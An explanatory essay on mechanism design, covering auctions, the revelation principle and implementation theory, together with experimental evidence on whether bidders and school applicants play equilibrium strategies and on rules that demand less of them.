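# Mechanism design with and without the assumption that players reach equilibrium

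## What does mechanism design assume about the people who will play?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game so that its players bring about an outcome the designer wants. The game may be an auction, a tax, a voting procedure or a system for assigning pupils to schools. Most economic theory takes an institution as given and tries to explain or forecast its results. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, describes the reverse approach, in which the theorist starts from a social goal and asks whether any institution could achieve it.

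A mechanism designer needs information that only the players have. An auctioneer who wants a painting to go to the bidder who values it most, for example, doesn't know what it is worth to each bidder. The auctioneer therefore needs rules under which the bidders' self-interested choices reveal enough of this information. Whether the rules do this depends on how people behave under them, so every design rests on some assumption about behaviour. The standard assumption is that the players will reach an equilibrium.

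### One auction and its vocabulary

Suppose a seller offers one painting to n bidders. Each bidder knows what the painting is worth to her, nobody else does, and learning the others' values would not change her own. Economists call this private values. Each bidder hands in one sealed bid, and the highest bid wins. Under the first-price rule, the winner pays her own bid. Under the second-price rule, she pays the highest losing bid. The winner's payoff is her value minus the price, and losers get nothing and pay nothing.

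The mechanism is the complete set of rules. It specifies which bids the seller accepts and, for every combination of bids, who gets the painting and who pays what. A bidder's type is her private information, here the value she places on the painting. A social choice function specifies the outcome the designer wants for each combination of types, for instance that the painting goes to whoever values it most. The seller cannot see the bidders' values, so the rules can depend only on bids, even though the goal depends on values. A bidder's strategy links values to bids by specifying a bid for every value she might have.

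To know whether the painting will reach the right person, the designer has to predict which strategies people will use. The prediction is easy if everyone has a dominant strategy, which is one that does at least as well as any other no matter what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. When players have private types, as bidders do, theorists mostly use Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player maximises expected payoff given correct beliefs about the others' likely types and the strategies they follow.

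### Bidding when the winner pays the second price

In the second-price auction, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Suppose a bidder values the painting at $80. If the highest rival bid is $60, any bid above $60 wins the painting for $60 and leaves her $20 better off, while a bid below $60 forgoes that gain. If the highest rival bid is $90, she can win only by paying $90 for a painting worth $80 to her. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does, and a bid of $80 wins whenever she would gain from winning and never when she would lose money. She does not need to know how many rivals she has, what they think the painting is worth or whether they are good at bidding.

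In a direct mechanism, participants just report their types. The mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is an equilibrium, and strategy-proof if truthful reporting is also a dominant strategy, as it is in the second-price auction.

Designers would always use strategy-proof rules if they could, but such rules are scarce. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, reviews the main negative results. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that when a group must choose among three or more alternatives and its members may rank them in any way, the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship. When participants can pay money, there are strategy-proof rules for financing a bridge or a drainage system, but the payments generally don't add up to the cost. Because of results like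 these, theorists turned towards Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which is easier to satisfy but assumes more about the players.

### Bidding when the winner pays her own bid

In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing even if she wins, so she should bid less. How much less depends on what she expects the others to bid. In the textbook case, the n bidders' values are drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and in equilibrium each bidder bids (n − 1)/n times her value. Brown University's *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025) proves this by assuming that all bidders but one follow the formula and showing that the remaining bidder does best by following it too.

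Call her value v and her bid z. A rival with value w bids (n − 1)w/n, so she beats that rival if w is below nz/(n − 1), which happens with probability nz/(n − 1). She has n − 1 rivals with independent values, so her chance of beating all of them is that number raised to the power n − 1. She gains v − z if she wins and nothing if she loses. Her expected payoff is therefore

(nz/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹ × (v − z).

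A higher bid makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. To find the best compromise, drop the constant and set the derivative of zⁿ⁻¹(v − z) to zero:

(n − 1)zⁿ⁻²(v − z) − zⁿ⁻¹ = 0.

Dividing by zⁿ⁻² gives (n − 1)(v − z) = z, so z = (n − 1)v/n. Each bidder bids half her value when there are two bidders and nine tenths of it when there are ten.

Everyone shades her bid by the same proportion, so the bidder with the highest value still wins. The seller also collects (n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, the same as in the second-price auction. This is a case of the revenue equivalence theorem, which Roger Myerson proved in general form in 1981. In equilibrium, a seller who cares about average revenue has no reason to prefer one auction to the other.

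The bidder has a much harder job in the first-price auction, however. To arrive at the equilibrium bid she needs all of the following:

- She knows how many rivals she has.
- She knows that their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and she takes it that they know this too.
- She cares only about her expected gain in money. A bidder who disliked risk would bid more, to make winning likelier.
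- She can solve the maximisation problem, or has some other way of hitting on the answer.
- She believes that every rival will bid exactly (n − 1)/n of his value, and she is right.

The last item is the hardest to justify. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2000) show in *Rationalizable Bidding in First-Price Auctions* that she cannot reason her way to the formula even if she is rational, is certain that her rivals are rational, is certain that they are certain of this, and so on.

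If one of two bidders has a value of 0.8, her equilibrium bid is 0.4. She is certain that her rival will bid less than his value, because he would gain nothing by bidding all of it. In the worst case, he bids just under his value. She could then bid 0.4, win with probability 0.4 and expect a gain of 0.16. She will therefore never bid more than 0.64, because even a certain win above that price would gain her less than 0.16. Her rival can work this out, she can work out that he can, and each further round of this reasoning lowers her maximum bid a little, but never to 0.4. Every positive bid below 0.48 survives all the rounds, because for each one she could hold some belief about her rival that makes it her best bid and is consistent with everyone being rational and certain of everyone else's rationality.

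To single out 0.4, we must also assume that her belief about her rival is correct. Bidders may not acquire correct beliefs through experience. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that they typically see only the others' bids, not the values behind them, and so learn little about anyone's strategy. Bidders in laboratory auctions do depart from the formula. In the second-price auction, the same assumptions about rationality imply truthful bidding without the assumption of correct beliefs. The two auctions look equivalent in equilibrium, but the designer has to assume much more to predict equilibrium bids in the first-price auction.

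### The revelation principle

A designer usually wants the best possible rules, but the set of possible rules is enormous. It includes auctions with several rounds, entry fees, secret reserve prices and haggling, and each of these games may have equilibria that are hard to compute. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. Under this principle, if a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome in an equilibrium where players report truthfully.

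The proof starts from any mechanism and any equilibrium of it. Let m(t) be the message that a participant of type t sends in that equilibrium. In the new mechanism, participants report their types to a trustworthy mediator, who sends m(t) into the old mechanism for anyone who reports t and carries out the result. If someone of type t could gain by reporting a different type, t′, she could also have gained in the old mechanism by sending m(t′) instead of m(t), so the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it produces the same outcome as before. If the old strategies were dominant, the new mechanism is strategy-proof.

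Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) works through an auction in which the winner pays twice the second-highest bid. Each bidder's dominant strategy is to bid half their value. If a mediator collects reports of value and submits half of each as a bid, the winner pays the second-highest reported value, as in an ordinary second-price auction. For a first-price auction with n bidders, the mediator would multiply every report by (n − 1)/n, and bidders could safely report their true values.

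The designer's gain is easiest to see in an example from Myerson's *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007). A seller owns an object that is worth either $0 or $80 to him and either $100 or $20 to the only buyer. Each person's two possible values are equally likely, and each person knows only their own value. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are the "eager" types, and the $80 seller and the $20 buyer are the "reluctant" types. Trade benefits both sides unless both are reluctant.

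Suppose a mediator asks the buyer and seller for their values, recommends trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two. An eager seller who tells the truth sells for $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, and expects to make $30. If he claims to be reluctant, he sells only to an eager buyer, but at $90, so he expects to make $45. He will therefore lie, and so will an eager buyer.

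The mediator can restore honesty by letting some deals fail, which makes the lie less attractive. When one party is eager and the other reluctant, the mediator lets them trade only with probability q, at a price that gives the eager one a profit of y. An eager party will be honest if 0.5qy + 25 is at least 0.5q(100 − y), which simplifies to q ≤ 25/(50 − y). A reluctant party will take part only if y is at most 20. The largest q that meets both conditions is 5/6, when y is 20, and the two traders then miss a worthwhile deal one time in twelve.

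The revelation principle extends this limit to every procedure the two might use, so long as they take part voluntarily and reach an equilibrium. Assuming equilibrium allowed Myerson to establish this without modelling how people bargain. The designer can search among truthful mechanisms alone, where the requirement of honesty is a set of inequalities, and never has to work out behaviour in any other game. The proof depends on the assumption because the mediator plays the equilibrium strategies on everyone's behalf. If people would have played differently in the original game, the truthful mechanism may not give the same result as the original.

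### One good equilibrium, or only good ones

The revelation principle deals with one equilibrium at a time. Truthful reporting may be only one of several equilibria, and the theorem does not rule out people settling on another. Even the second-price auction has bad equilibria. If values lie between 0 and 1, one bidder could always bid 1 while all the others always bid 0. Nobody can gain by changing their bid, because anyone who outbids the high bidder must pay 1. The high bidder therefore gets the painting for nothing, no matter how little she values it.

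This problem is more severe when one buyer trades with one seller. In a double auction, each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at a price between the two. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a proof that this game has infinitely many equilibria, including some that are as good as any mechanism can achieve and others in which the traders gain nothing.

A cautious designer will therefore ask for more, namely that every equilibrium be good. Maskin gives the example of an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. In state 1 of the world Alice ranks the fuels gas, oil, coal, nuclear, and Bob ranks them nuclear, oil, coal, gas. In state 2 Alice's order is nuclear, gas, coal, oil, and Bob's is oil, gas, coal, nuclear. The authority wants a fuel that is first or second on both lists, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice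 and Bob know the state and the authority does not. Asking them is no use, since Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so each would always give the same answer. Instead the authority lets Alice choose a row of this table and Bob a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | oil | coal |
| **Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice chooses, and Alice, expecting Left, picks Top, so they get oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob chooses, and Bob, expecting Bottom, picks Right, so they get gas. Neither state has any other equilibrium. Even in this small game, one player in each state has to predict what the other will do.

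Maskin proved in 1977 that a designer can achieve a goal in this stricter sense only if the goal is monotonic. A goal is monotonic if an outcome that is right in one state is also right in any other state where it has not fallen below any alternative in anyone's ranking. With at least three participants, monotonicity is also sufficient if the goal meets one mild extra condition, which is that an outcome must count as right whenever all participants but one rank it first.

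The mechanisms that theorists built to prove such results are fragile. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, note that in Maskin's construction each participant must describe everyone's preferences. They add that when designers apply the idea to the exchange of goods, the slightest deviation by one person can lead to very bad outcomes. Using such a mechanism to guard against unwanted equilibria therefore makes the designer more vulnerable if people don't play an equilibrium.

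### Two ways to use a prediction

Mechanism design grew out of a debate about socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that central planning could match the market, Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied it, and neither side had the mathematics to settle it. Hayek argued in 1945 that economic institutions serve to communicate knowledge scattered among many people. Leonid Hurwicz made this idea precise. He defined a mechanism as a system of messages in 1960 and introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. William Vickrey analysed the first-price and second-price auctions in 1961. Gibbard stated an early version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, extended it to Bayesian Nash equilibrium later in the decade. Myerson used it in 1981 to find the auction that earns a seller the most. Vickrey shared the Nobel prize in 1996, and Hurwicz,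 Maskin and Myerson shared it in 2007.

Postlewaite and Schmeidler, who both contributed to the early literature, recall that theorists relied on Nash equilibrium because it seemed the "least flawed" concept that gave interesting results, not because they found it especially compelling. Maskin, in a footnote, calls it a prediction of how individuals will behave, in which case a designer may wonder whether a better prediction is available.

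An equilibrium designer treats equilibrium as a constraint and looks for the mechanism with the best equilibrium outcome. A forecasting designer starts from a forecast of behaviour, which gives the probability of each thing participants might do under each candidate set of rules. The forecast may come from past data, a psychological model or a simulation. The designer then works out the average result under each candidate and picks the one with the best average.

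In the earlier example of a seller with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, an equilibrium designer expects to earn 1/3 from either a first-price or a second-price auction, and so is indifferent between them. A forecasting designer might have good evidence that people like these bid 60% of their value in first-price auctions and their full value in second-price ones. The higher of the two values is 2/3 on average, so this designer expects the first-price auction to bring in 0.4 and chooses it. If the evidence were for bids of 40% instead, the designer would expect only about 0.27 from the first-price auction and would choose the second-price one.

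David Wolpert has argued for forecasts of this kind on principle. In *A Predictive Theory of Games* (2005), he argues that an equilibrium concept treats every combination of strategies outside equilibrium as impossible, whereas in ordinary probability theory any combination may occur and the theorist's job is to say how likely each one is. Wolpert and Bono argue in *Distribution-valued Solution Concepts* (2014) that a regulator who has such a probability distribution can use standard decision theory to choose among mechanisms, even where conventional mechanism design offers no advice.

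*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) builds a forecasting designer out of neural networks. In its game, four people with unequal endowments decide, over ten rounds, how much to pay into a common fund, which grows by 60% before the mechanism divides it among them. Equilibrium analysis gives clear predictions for simple rules. Rational players contribute nothing if everyone gets an equal share, and everything if shares are proportional to contributions. The researchers set this analysis aside and recorded how people actually played and which version of the game they voted to play again. They trained one set of networks to imitate those contributions and votes, then adjusted the rule for dividing the fund until it won as many of the imitated votes as possible. They assumed nothing about what the players wanted or how well they reasoned. But the imitators had learned from people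 playing under the old rule, so after each redesign the researchers recruited new groups to play under the new one. They collected data seven times in all, from 1,656 people.

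## When do people play the equilibrium, and when do they not?

A forecast of behaviour is worth collecting only if people depart from equilibrium enough to change which rules a designer should choose. Economists have looked for such departures mostly in the laboratory, where an experimenter can assign participants values for the item on sale, pay them their profits in cash and compare their bids with the equilibrium bids. Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what people want, so they can seldom prove that anyone has made a mistake.

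### Bidding when values are private

In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) had students at the University of Houston bid in groups of five or ten. Each student started with $10, received a new random value between $0 and $28.30 for each auction and kept any profits. After each auction, the students saw every bid and the value of the person who made it, which bidders outside the lab hardly ever see.

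Besides first-price and second-price auctions, Kagel and Levin ran a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. Nobody uses this rule outside the laboratory, so the students could not have brought habits to it. In equilibrium they should bid more than their values. Bidding slightly above value changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid lies between the bidder's value and bid, and then the third-highest bid, which sets the price, is probably still below value. With n bidders whose values are drawn uniformly from an interval starting at zero, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/(n − 2) times value, which is a third more than value when there are five bidders.

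The table compares the equilibrium for five bidders with what the smaller groups did. Bids within five cents of value count as equal to value.

| Rule | Equilibrium bid | Bids below value | Bids at value | Bids above value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 80% of value | 92% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Second-price | value | 6% | 27% | 67% |
| Third-price | 133% of value | 4% | 6% | 90% |

Equilibrium theory correctly predicts how bids shift when the price rule changes, even for a rule the students had never seen. It also does well at predicting how bids change with the number of bidders. It predicts that first-price bids rise when there are more rivals, and all ten students who bid in both group sizes at once raised theirs on average. It predicts that third-price bids fall, and on average they did, although a sizable minority of students raised theirs.

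The theory predicts the level of bids less well. In the smaller first-price auctions, 78% of bids were above the equilibrium. In the second-price auctions, two thirds of bids were above the bidder's value, which can never help the bidder. Students in these auctions bid about a dollar above their values, whether those values were high or low.

Risk aversion could explain the high bids in first-price auctions, but not bids above value in second-price auctions, where bidding one's true value is best whatever one's attitude to risk. The third-price auction provides another check, because risk-averse bidders should bid less there than the equilibrium for people who care only about expected money. Most bids were below that equilibrium in the smaller groups, but about 60% were above it in groups of ten. Kagel and Levin conclude that the bids reflected both some risk aversion and error.

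The errors persisted because they rarely lost bidders money. A bidder in a second-price auction who bids too much loses money only if the second-highest bid falls between her value and her bid. In groups of five, winners lost money a quarter of the time, so a given bidder lost money in only about one auction in twenty. Overbidders who won otherwise made a profit and had no reason to think they had made a mistake. Only 2 of 21 students finished with a run of five or more truthful bids. Bidders come much closer to bidding their values when the price rises openly and they must decide when to drop out.

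These errors affect a seller's revenue. In groups of five, the first-price auction raised significantly more than the second-price auction, contrary to revenue equivalence. In groups of ten, Kagel and Levin found no significant difference.

### The winner's curse

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. Oil companies bidding for a drilling site are the usual example. Suppose five companies each make an estimate that may be wrong by up to $12 million in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the five is on average $8 million too high. If the company with the highest estimate wins and took that estimate at face value, it will probably overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

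In equilibrium, bidders avoid the winner's curse by basing their bids on what the item would be worth if their own estimate were the highest. The more rivals they have, the more they should lower that estimate. In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (1986), Kagel and Levin found that experienced bidders made money in groups of three or four but lost money in groups of six or seven.

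According to equilibrium theory, a seller can raise revenue by publishing information about the item's value, because bidders who are less uncertain bid less cautiously. This worked when bidders were avoiding the winner's curse, but when they were suffering from it, the information lowered revenue by showing the most optimistic bidders that they had overestimated the item's value.

Kagel and Levin (1993) attribute the contrast to the difficulty of the task. Private-value bidders have to think only about strategy, whereas common-value bidders must also infer what winning would imply about the item's value, before they know whether they have won.

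### How large are the errors?

Experimenters have used different values, group sizes and measures, which makes it hard to compare errors across auctions. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, put the human results on one scale so that they could compare them with bids from language models. Their measure is

100 × (average distance between actual and theoretical bids) ÷ (average theoretical bid).

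If theoretical bids average $20 and people miss them by $2 on average, in either direction, the deviation is 10%. The theoretical bid is the bidder's value in a second-price auction with private values, and the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction. The September 2026 version gives these figures for people:

| | Second-price | First-price |
|---|---|---|
| Private values | 5.6% | 24.8% |
| Common values | 18.2% | 47.6% |

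On this scale, people do worse when they have to work out how much to shade their bids, and even worse when they also have to allow for the winner's curse.

The levels are rough, however, because the old studies mostly published summaries, such as the share of bids above value, rather than individual bids. For private values, Shah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these summaries, generated artificial bids from it and measured how far those bids were from the theory. When they varied the model's settings within what the summaries allow, this distance ranged from 4.5% to 6.8% for the second-price auction and from 22.3% to 27.3% for the first-price auction.

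The first-price range is too narrow, because the reconstruction assumes that people bid roughly their full values. With five bidders the equilibrium bid is 80% of value, so a person who bids her full value is 25% above it. The 24.8% figure therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption. Kagel and Levin's students bid less than their values 92% of the time, so their actual deviation was probably smaller. The ranking of the two auctions is more believable, because in the smaller groups 27% of second-price bids were within five cents of the theoretical bid, compared with 2% of first-price bids.

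The common-value figures are even rougher, because Shah and colleagues derived them from profits, scaled them differently and could not give an uncertainty range for them.

### Misreporting to schools and hospitals

Many school systems, and the programme that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals, use deferred acceptance. In the school version, students submit ranked lists, and the system first applies to each student's top choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. The system then applies to the next school on each rejected student's list, and a school may drop a student it was holding for a new applicant with higher priority. This repeats until no one is rejected. Because no place is final until the end, a student who is rejected by her first choice is no less likely to get into her second than if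 she had ranked it first. Truthful ranking is therefore a dominant strategy for students.

Many people still misreport. In a laboratory experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez (2006), about 30% of the participants playing students did not submit their true rankings. Rees-Jones and Shorrer review later work in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* (2023) and find that misreporting persists despite advice, training and experience.

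In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found a way to detect misreporting by people whose careers were at stake. Israeli applicants to graduate programmes in psychology could rank the same programme twice, with and without a scholarship. The scholarships were worth from about $2,000 a year to more than $20,000, carried prestige and came with no obligations. The organisers kept the lists secret and told applicants repeatedly that misreporting could only harm them. An applicant who ranked the unfunded place higher, or listed only the unfunded place, had almost certainly misreported.

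In work published as *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, researchers found such a mistake on 137 of the 704 lists where it was possible, or 19.5%. In a follow-up survey, applicants mostly said they thought their chances were slim or wanted to improve their odds of admission. But asking for the scholarship could not have reduced anyone's chance of an unfunded place.

Of 130 applicants who misreported, only between 3 and 10 lost a scholarship because of it. Applicants whom no programme wanted were more than twice as likely to misreport as the rest. Hassidim and colleagues found the same tendency in an experiment by Shengwu Li, in which participants were told their random priority numbers, ranked four cash prizes, and then received them in order of priority. Even though the prizes were sums of money, 29% of the lists did not rank them from largest to smallest, and people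 with the lowest priority were about 37 percentage points more likely to misrank than those with the highest. Each of these mistakes cost 21 cents on average, in a game where people typically earned 64 cents a round.

In a survey by Alex Rees-Jones, 17% of 579 American medical students said that the list they submitted for hospital matching did not reflect their true preferences. Only 5% gave a strategic reason. Surveys like this may understate misreporting, because in the Israeli study only 29 of the 53 survey respondents who had demonstrably misreported admitted it.

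Explaining the procedure better may not be enough to get people to rank truthfully. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) taught people to work through deferred acceptance and calculate its results. Many learned this without grasping that truthful ranking was in their interest. Those who did grasp it well enough nearly always ranked truthfully.

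### Do the incentives themselves work?

People may misreport because they are confused, or because they understand the incentives but don't want what the designer assumes they want. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) divides the experimental tests into two groups. Indirect tests examine how people behave inside a mechanism. Direct tests offer people the payoffs without the mechanism and check whether they choose the option meant for them.

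The same researchers had earlier applied both tests to a popular method of paying people to state their beliefs. In Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, participants stated the probability q that a hidden urn was red and not blue. They then won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. For someone who believes the true probability is p, the overall chance of winning is

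1 − p + p² − (q − p)².

The chance of winning is highest when q equals p, so anyone who wants to maximize it should be honest, whatever her attitude to risk. The experimenters told participants the true probability, so any other answer was easy to detect.

Participants who could see the winning chances attached to each answer gave false answers 41.5% of the time. Those who knew only that honesty gave them the best chance did so 21.7% of the time. A third group learned the winning chances gradually from feedback, and its rate of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In the direct test, participants chose among pairs of winning chances, and most failed to choose the best pair.

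The false answers tended towards 50%. If the true probability of red is 80%, answering 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Some people apparently like this protection against the less likely outcome, which lowers their overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. The method is incentive compatible in theory, but it works better when participants don't know exactly what the incentives are.

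### Markets that work without much calculation

Some of the earliest market experiments had far more encouraging results. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Vernon Smith gave each student buyer a card showing the most she could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each student seller a card showing the least he could accept. In the first session, 11 buyers and 11 sellers had limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Anyone could call out an offer at any time and anyone on the other side could accept it, a format economists call a continuous double auction.

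At a price of $2, six buyers and six sellers would be willing to trade, so supply equals demand. Nobody in the room had the information to calculate that price, but over a few rounds of trading, prices moved close to it. Smith got similar results in most of his other sessions, which used different limits.

This is good evidence for the competitive price as a forecast, but weaker evidence that the traders were optimising. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed why in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). They replaced the people with computer programs that named prices at random but could not trade at a loss. These markets achieved nearly 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets of human traders. When they let the programs trade at a loss, efficiency was much lower.

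Smith's numbers help explain why random traders do so well. A buyer with a limit of $3.25 can name any price up to that amount and will soon name one that some seller accepts. A buyer with a limit of $0.75 can trade with only one of the 11 sellers, and only at exactly that price. So most of the people who ought to trade do, even without a strategy.

Random traders' prices remain erratic from one round to the next, while human traders' prices settle down. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders' average price can also be far from the competitive price when supply and demand are lopsided.

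Random traders would not do well under every set of rules, either. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values drawn from the same uniform distribution starting at zero, and each bids a random amount between zero and her value. The bidder with the lower value then wins a quarter of the time.

### The defence of equilibrium

David Levine argues in *Is Behavioral Economics Doomed?* (2012) that equilibrium theory has a much better record than its critics suggest. In his view, it predicts well when people have had time to learn a game, and many of its apparent failures occur when mistakes barely reduce a player's payoff.

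Levine's favourite evidence includes a voting experiment that he and Thomas Palfrey published in 2007. Participants belonged to a larger or a smaller party, and each had a private cost of voting. The equilibrium is far too complicated to work out on the spot. It predicts that turnout will be lower in large electorates, higher when the parties are closely matched and higher among supporters of the smaller party. All three patterns appeared in electorates of 3 to 51 people. The predictions of turnout levels were less accurate, as people voted less than predicted in small electorates and more than predicted in large ones.

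In a 1989 critique of first-price auction experiments, Glenn Harrison pointed out that bidders' mistakes can cost them very little. Suppose a bidder in Kagel and Levin's five-bidder first-price auction has a value of $20 and her rivals bid the equilibrium amounts. Her best bid is $16, which earns her about $1.00 on average. A bid of $17 earns her about 95 cents, so overbidding by a dollar costs her less than a nickel on average, and she could hardly notice the difference from her own results.

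Theorists can allow for this by using approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than some small amount by changing strategy. Much laboratory behaviour that violates exact equilibrium is consistent with the approximate version. But approximate equilibrium is less useful to a designer than to a theorist, because many different patterns of behaviour may qualify. If all five bidders bid 85% of their values when the equilibrium is 80%, each gives up very little, but the seller earns 6% more. A seller who ignored such a difference could easily choose the wrong auction when two have similar equilibrium revenues.

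### When to trust an equilibrium forecast

Equilibrium theory predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. A seller can rely on it to predict whether more bidders will push up bids in a first-price auction, but should use data to estimate how much the auction will earn. Even the predicted direction is doubtful when bidders must make difficult inferences, as the experiments on publishing information about common values show.

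Experience helps people reach equilibrium most when they face the same rules many times and can tell which of their actions lost them money. A student typically applies to graduate school once or twice, and afterwards sees only where she ended up. A bidder in second-price auctions may play many rounds and still get misleading feedback, because overbidding often ends in a profit. Equilibrium is a safer forecast for professional traders than for these students or bidders.

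Whether people play the equilibrium depends on how much they would lose by choosing a slightly worse action, and this loss can be tiny even when the prize is large. For example, applicants with almost no chance of a scholarship have little to lose by ranking it badly. The authority running the match may still draw the wrong conclusions if it uses the rankings to judge what applicants want.

Mechanisms also differ in how much error they can tolerate. A continuous double auction can distribute goods well even if every trader is careless. At the other extreme, a mechanism might work only if all 20 participants play their equilibrium strategies. If each does so 95% of the time, independently of the others, the mechanism will work about 36% of the time.

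## Can a designer avoid having to predict behaviour?

A designer who doubts that people will reach an equilibrium can avoid forecasting what they will do instead by looking for rules that provably work under many different beliefs and mistakes. Economists have developed several guarantees of this kind, most of which assume less about the players than Bayesian Nash equilibrium does. However, a designer who assumes less can guarantee fewer goals.

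### When the rules depend on exact beliefs

In 1987 the game theorist Robert Wilson criticised his field for assuming too much common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Wilson accepted this assumption for the rules of an auction, which the auctioneer can announce, but not for the probabilities that one bidder assigns to another's preferences.

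Rules that rely on such probabilities can perform very well in theory. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, retell how Myerson ran three small auction problems on a university mainframe in the late 1970s. In two of them the bidders' values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if he had known the values. In the third the values were independent, and the seller earned less because the bidders' information was private.

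Here is an example of how a seller can exploit correlation. Each of two bidders values a painting at either $100 or $10, and each thinks the other shares her value with probability 2/3. The seller asks for their values and applies these rules:

- If both report $100, a coin toss decides which of them buys the painting for $100.
- If only one reports $100, she buys the painting for $100 and the other bidder pays a $30 penalty.
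- If both report $10, a coin toss decides who gets the painting plus $5, and the other gets $15.

An honest $10 bidder expects to make (2/3 × 15) − (1/3 × 30) = 0, so she is just willing to take part. An honest $100 bidder also makes nothing. If she claims to be a $10 bidder, she gains $60 on average when her rival reports $10 and pays $30 when her rival reports $100, so she expects (1/3 × 60) − (2/3 × 30) = 0. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the seller captures the painting's full value to the bidder who values it most.

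Now suppose the probability is really 60%, and the bidders know this but the seller does not. An honest $10 bidder would expect to lose $3, so she would stay away. If she took part, a $100 bidder could gain $6 on average by lying.

The seller might try to fix this by also asking bidders for their beliefs and basing the side payments on their answers. Brooks and Du doubt that people could play such a complicated mechanism as intended, so equilibrium would no longer be a convincing prediction.

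### Rules that work for any beliefs

*Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) examines what a designer can achieve without knowing what the players believe about each other. When values are private, requiring the design to work whatever the players believe leads to strategy-proof rules. A bidder might be certain that her rivals have a particular set of values and will report them honestly. Honesty must then be her best response to those reports. Since she could be certain of any set of values, honesty must be her best response to every set of reports, which makes it a dominant strategy.

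In a common-value auction, a bidder's payoff also depends on what her rivals know. The natural requirement there is ex post equilibrium, in which each player does best by being honest if the others are honest, whatever their types turn out to be. Bergemann and Morris show that this requirement is equivalent to having the rules work for all beliefs if the designer has a single right outcome in mind for each combination of types, or if she can make any payments she likes. The equivalence can fail when payments have to balance.

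A designer can also compare mechanisms by their worst case. Brooks and Du define a mechanism's guarantee as the lowest payoff the designer could get from it across all the information the players might have and all equilibria. She then doesn't have to predict the players' beliefs, but she still assumes that they reach some equilibrium.

### What strategy-proofness costs

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a designer who insists on a strategy-proof voting rule may have to accept a dictator, a voter whose first choice always wins. The theorem applies to rules that don't use lotteries.

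A special case shows where the difficulty comes from. Three voters have these rankings, and the rule must choose any alternative that a majority ranks first:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | A | B | C |
| **Ben** | B | C | A |
| **Cat** | C | A | B |

Nobody has a majority, so the rule may choose any of the three. If it chooses A, Ben gets his last choice. He prefers C to A, and could have given C a majority by claiming to rank C first. If the rule chooses B, Cat can do better by claiming to rank A first, and if it chooses C, Ann can do better by claiming to rank B first. Whichever it chooses, someone has a reason to lie. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that dropping the majority requirement solves this only by allowing dictatorship.

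A designer can avoid this result if she knows something about people's preferences. Suppose five flatmates are choosing a temperature for their flat, and each prefers temperatures closer to his or her own ideal. If they report their ideals and adopt the middle one, nobody can gain by lying. Someone who wants the flat warmer than the middle report can change the result only by reporting a temperature below it, which makes the flat colder. Payments also help, as in the second-price auction.

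### Making the best choice obvious

A designer who finds a strategy-proof rule still has to predict that people will recognise their dominant strategy, and Kagel and Levin's overbidders did not recognise theirs. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) therefore proposes a stricter test. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a player might first depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy.

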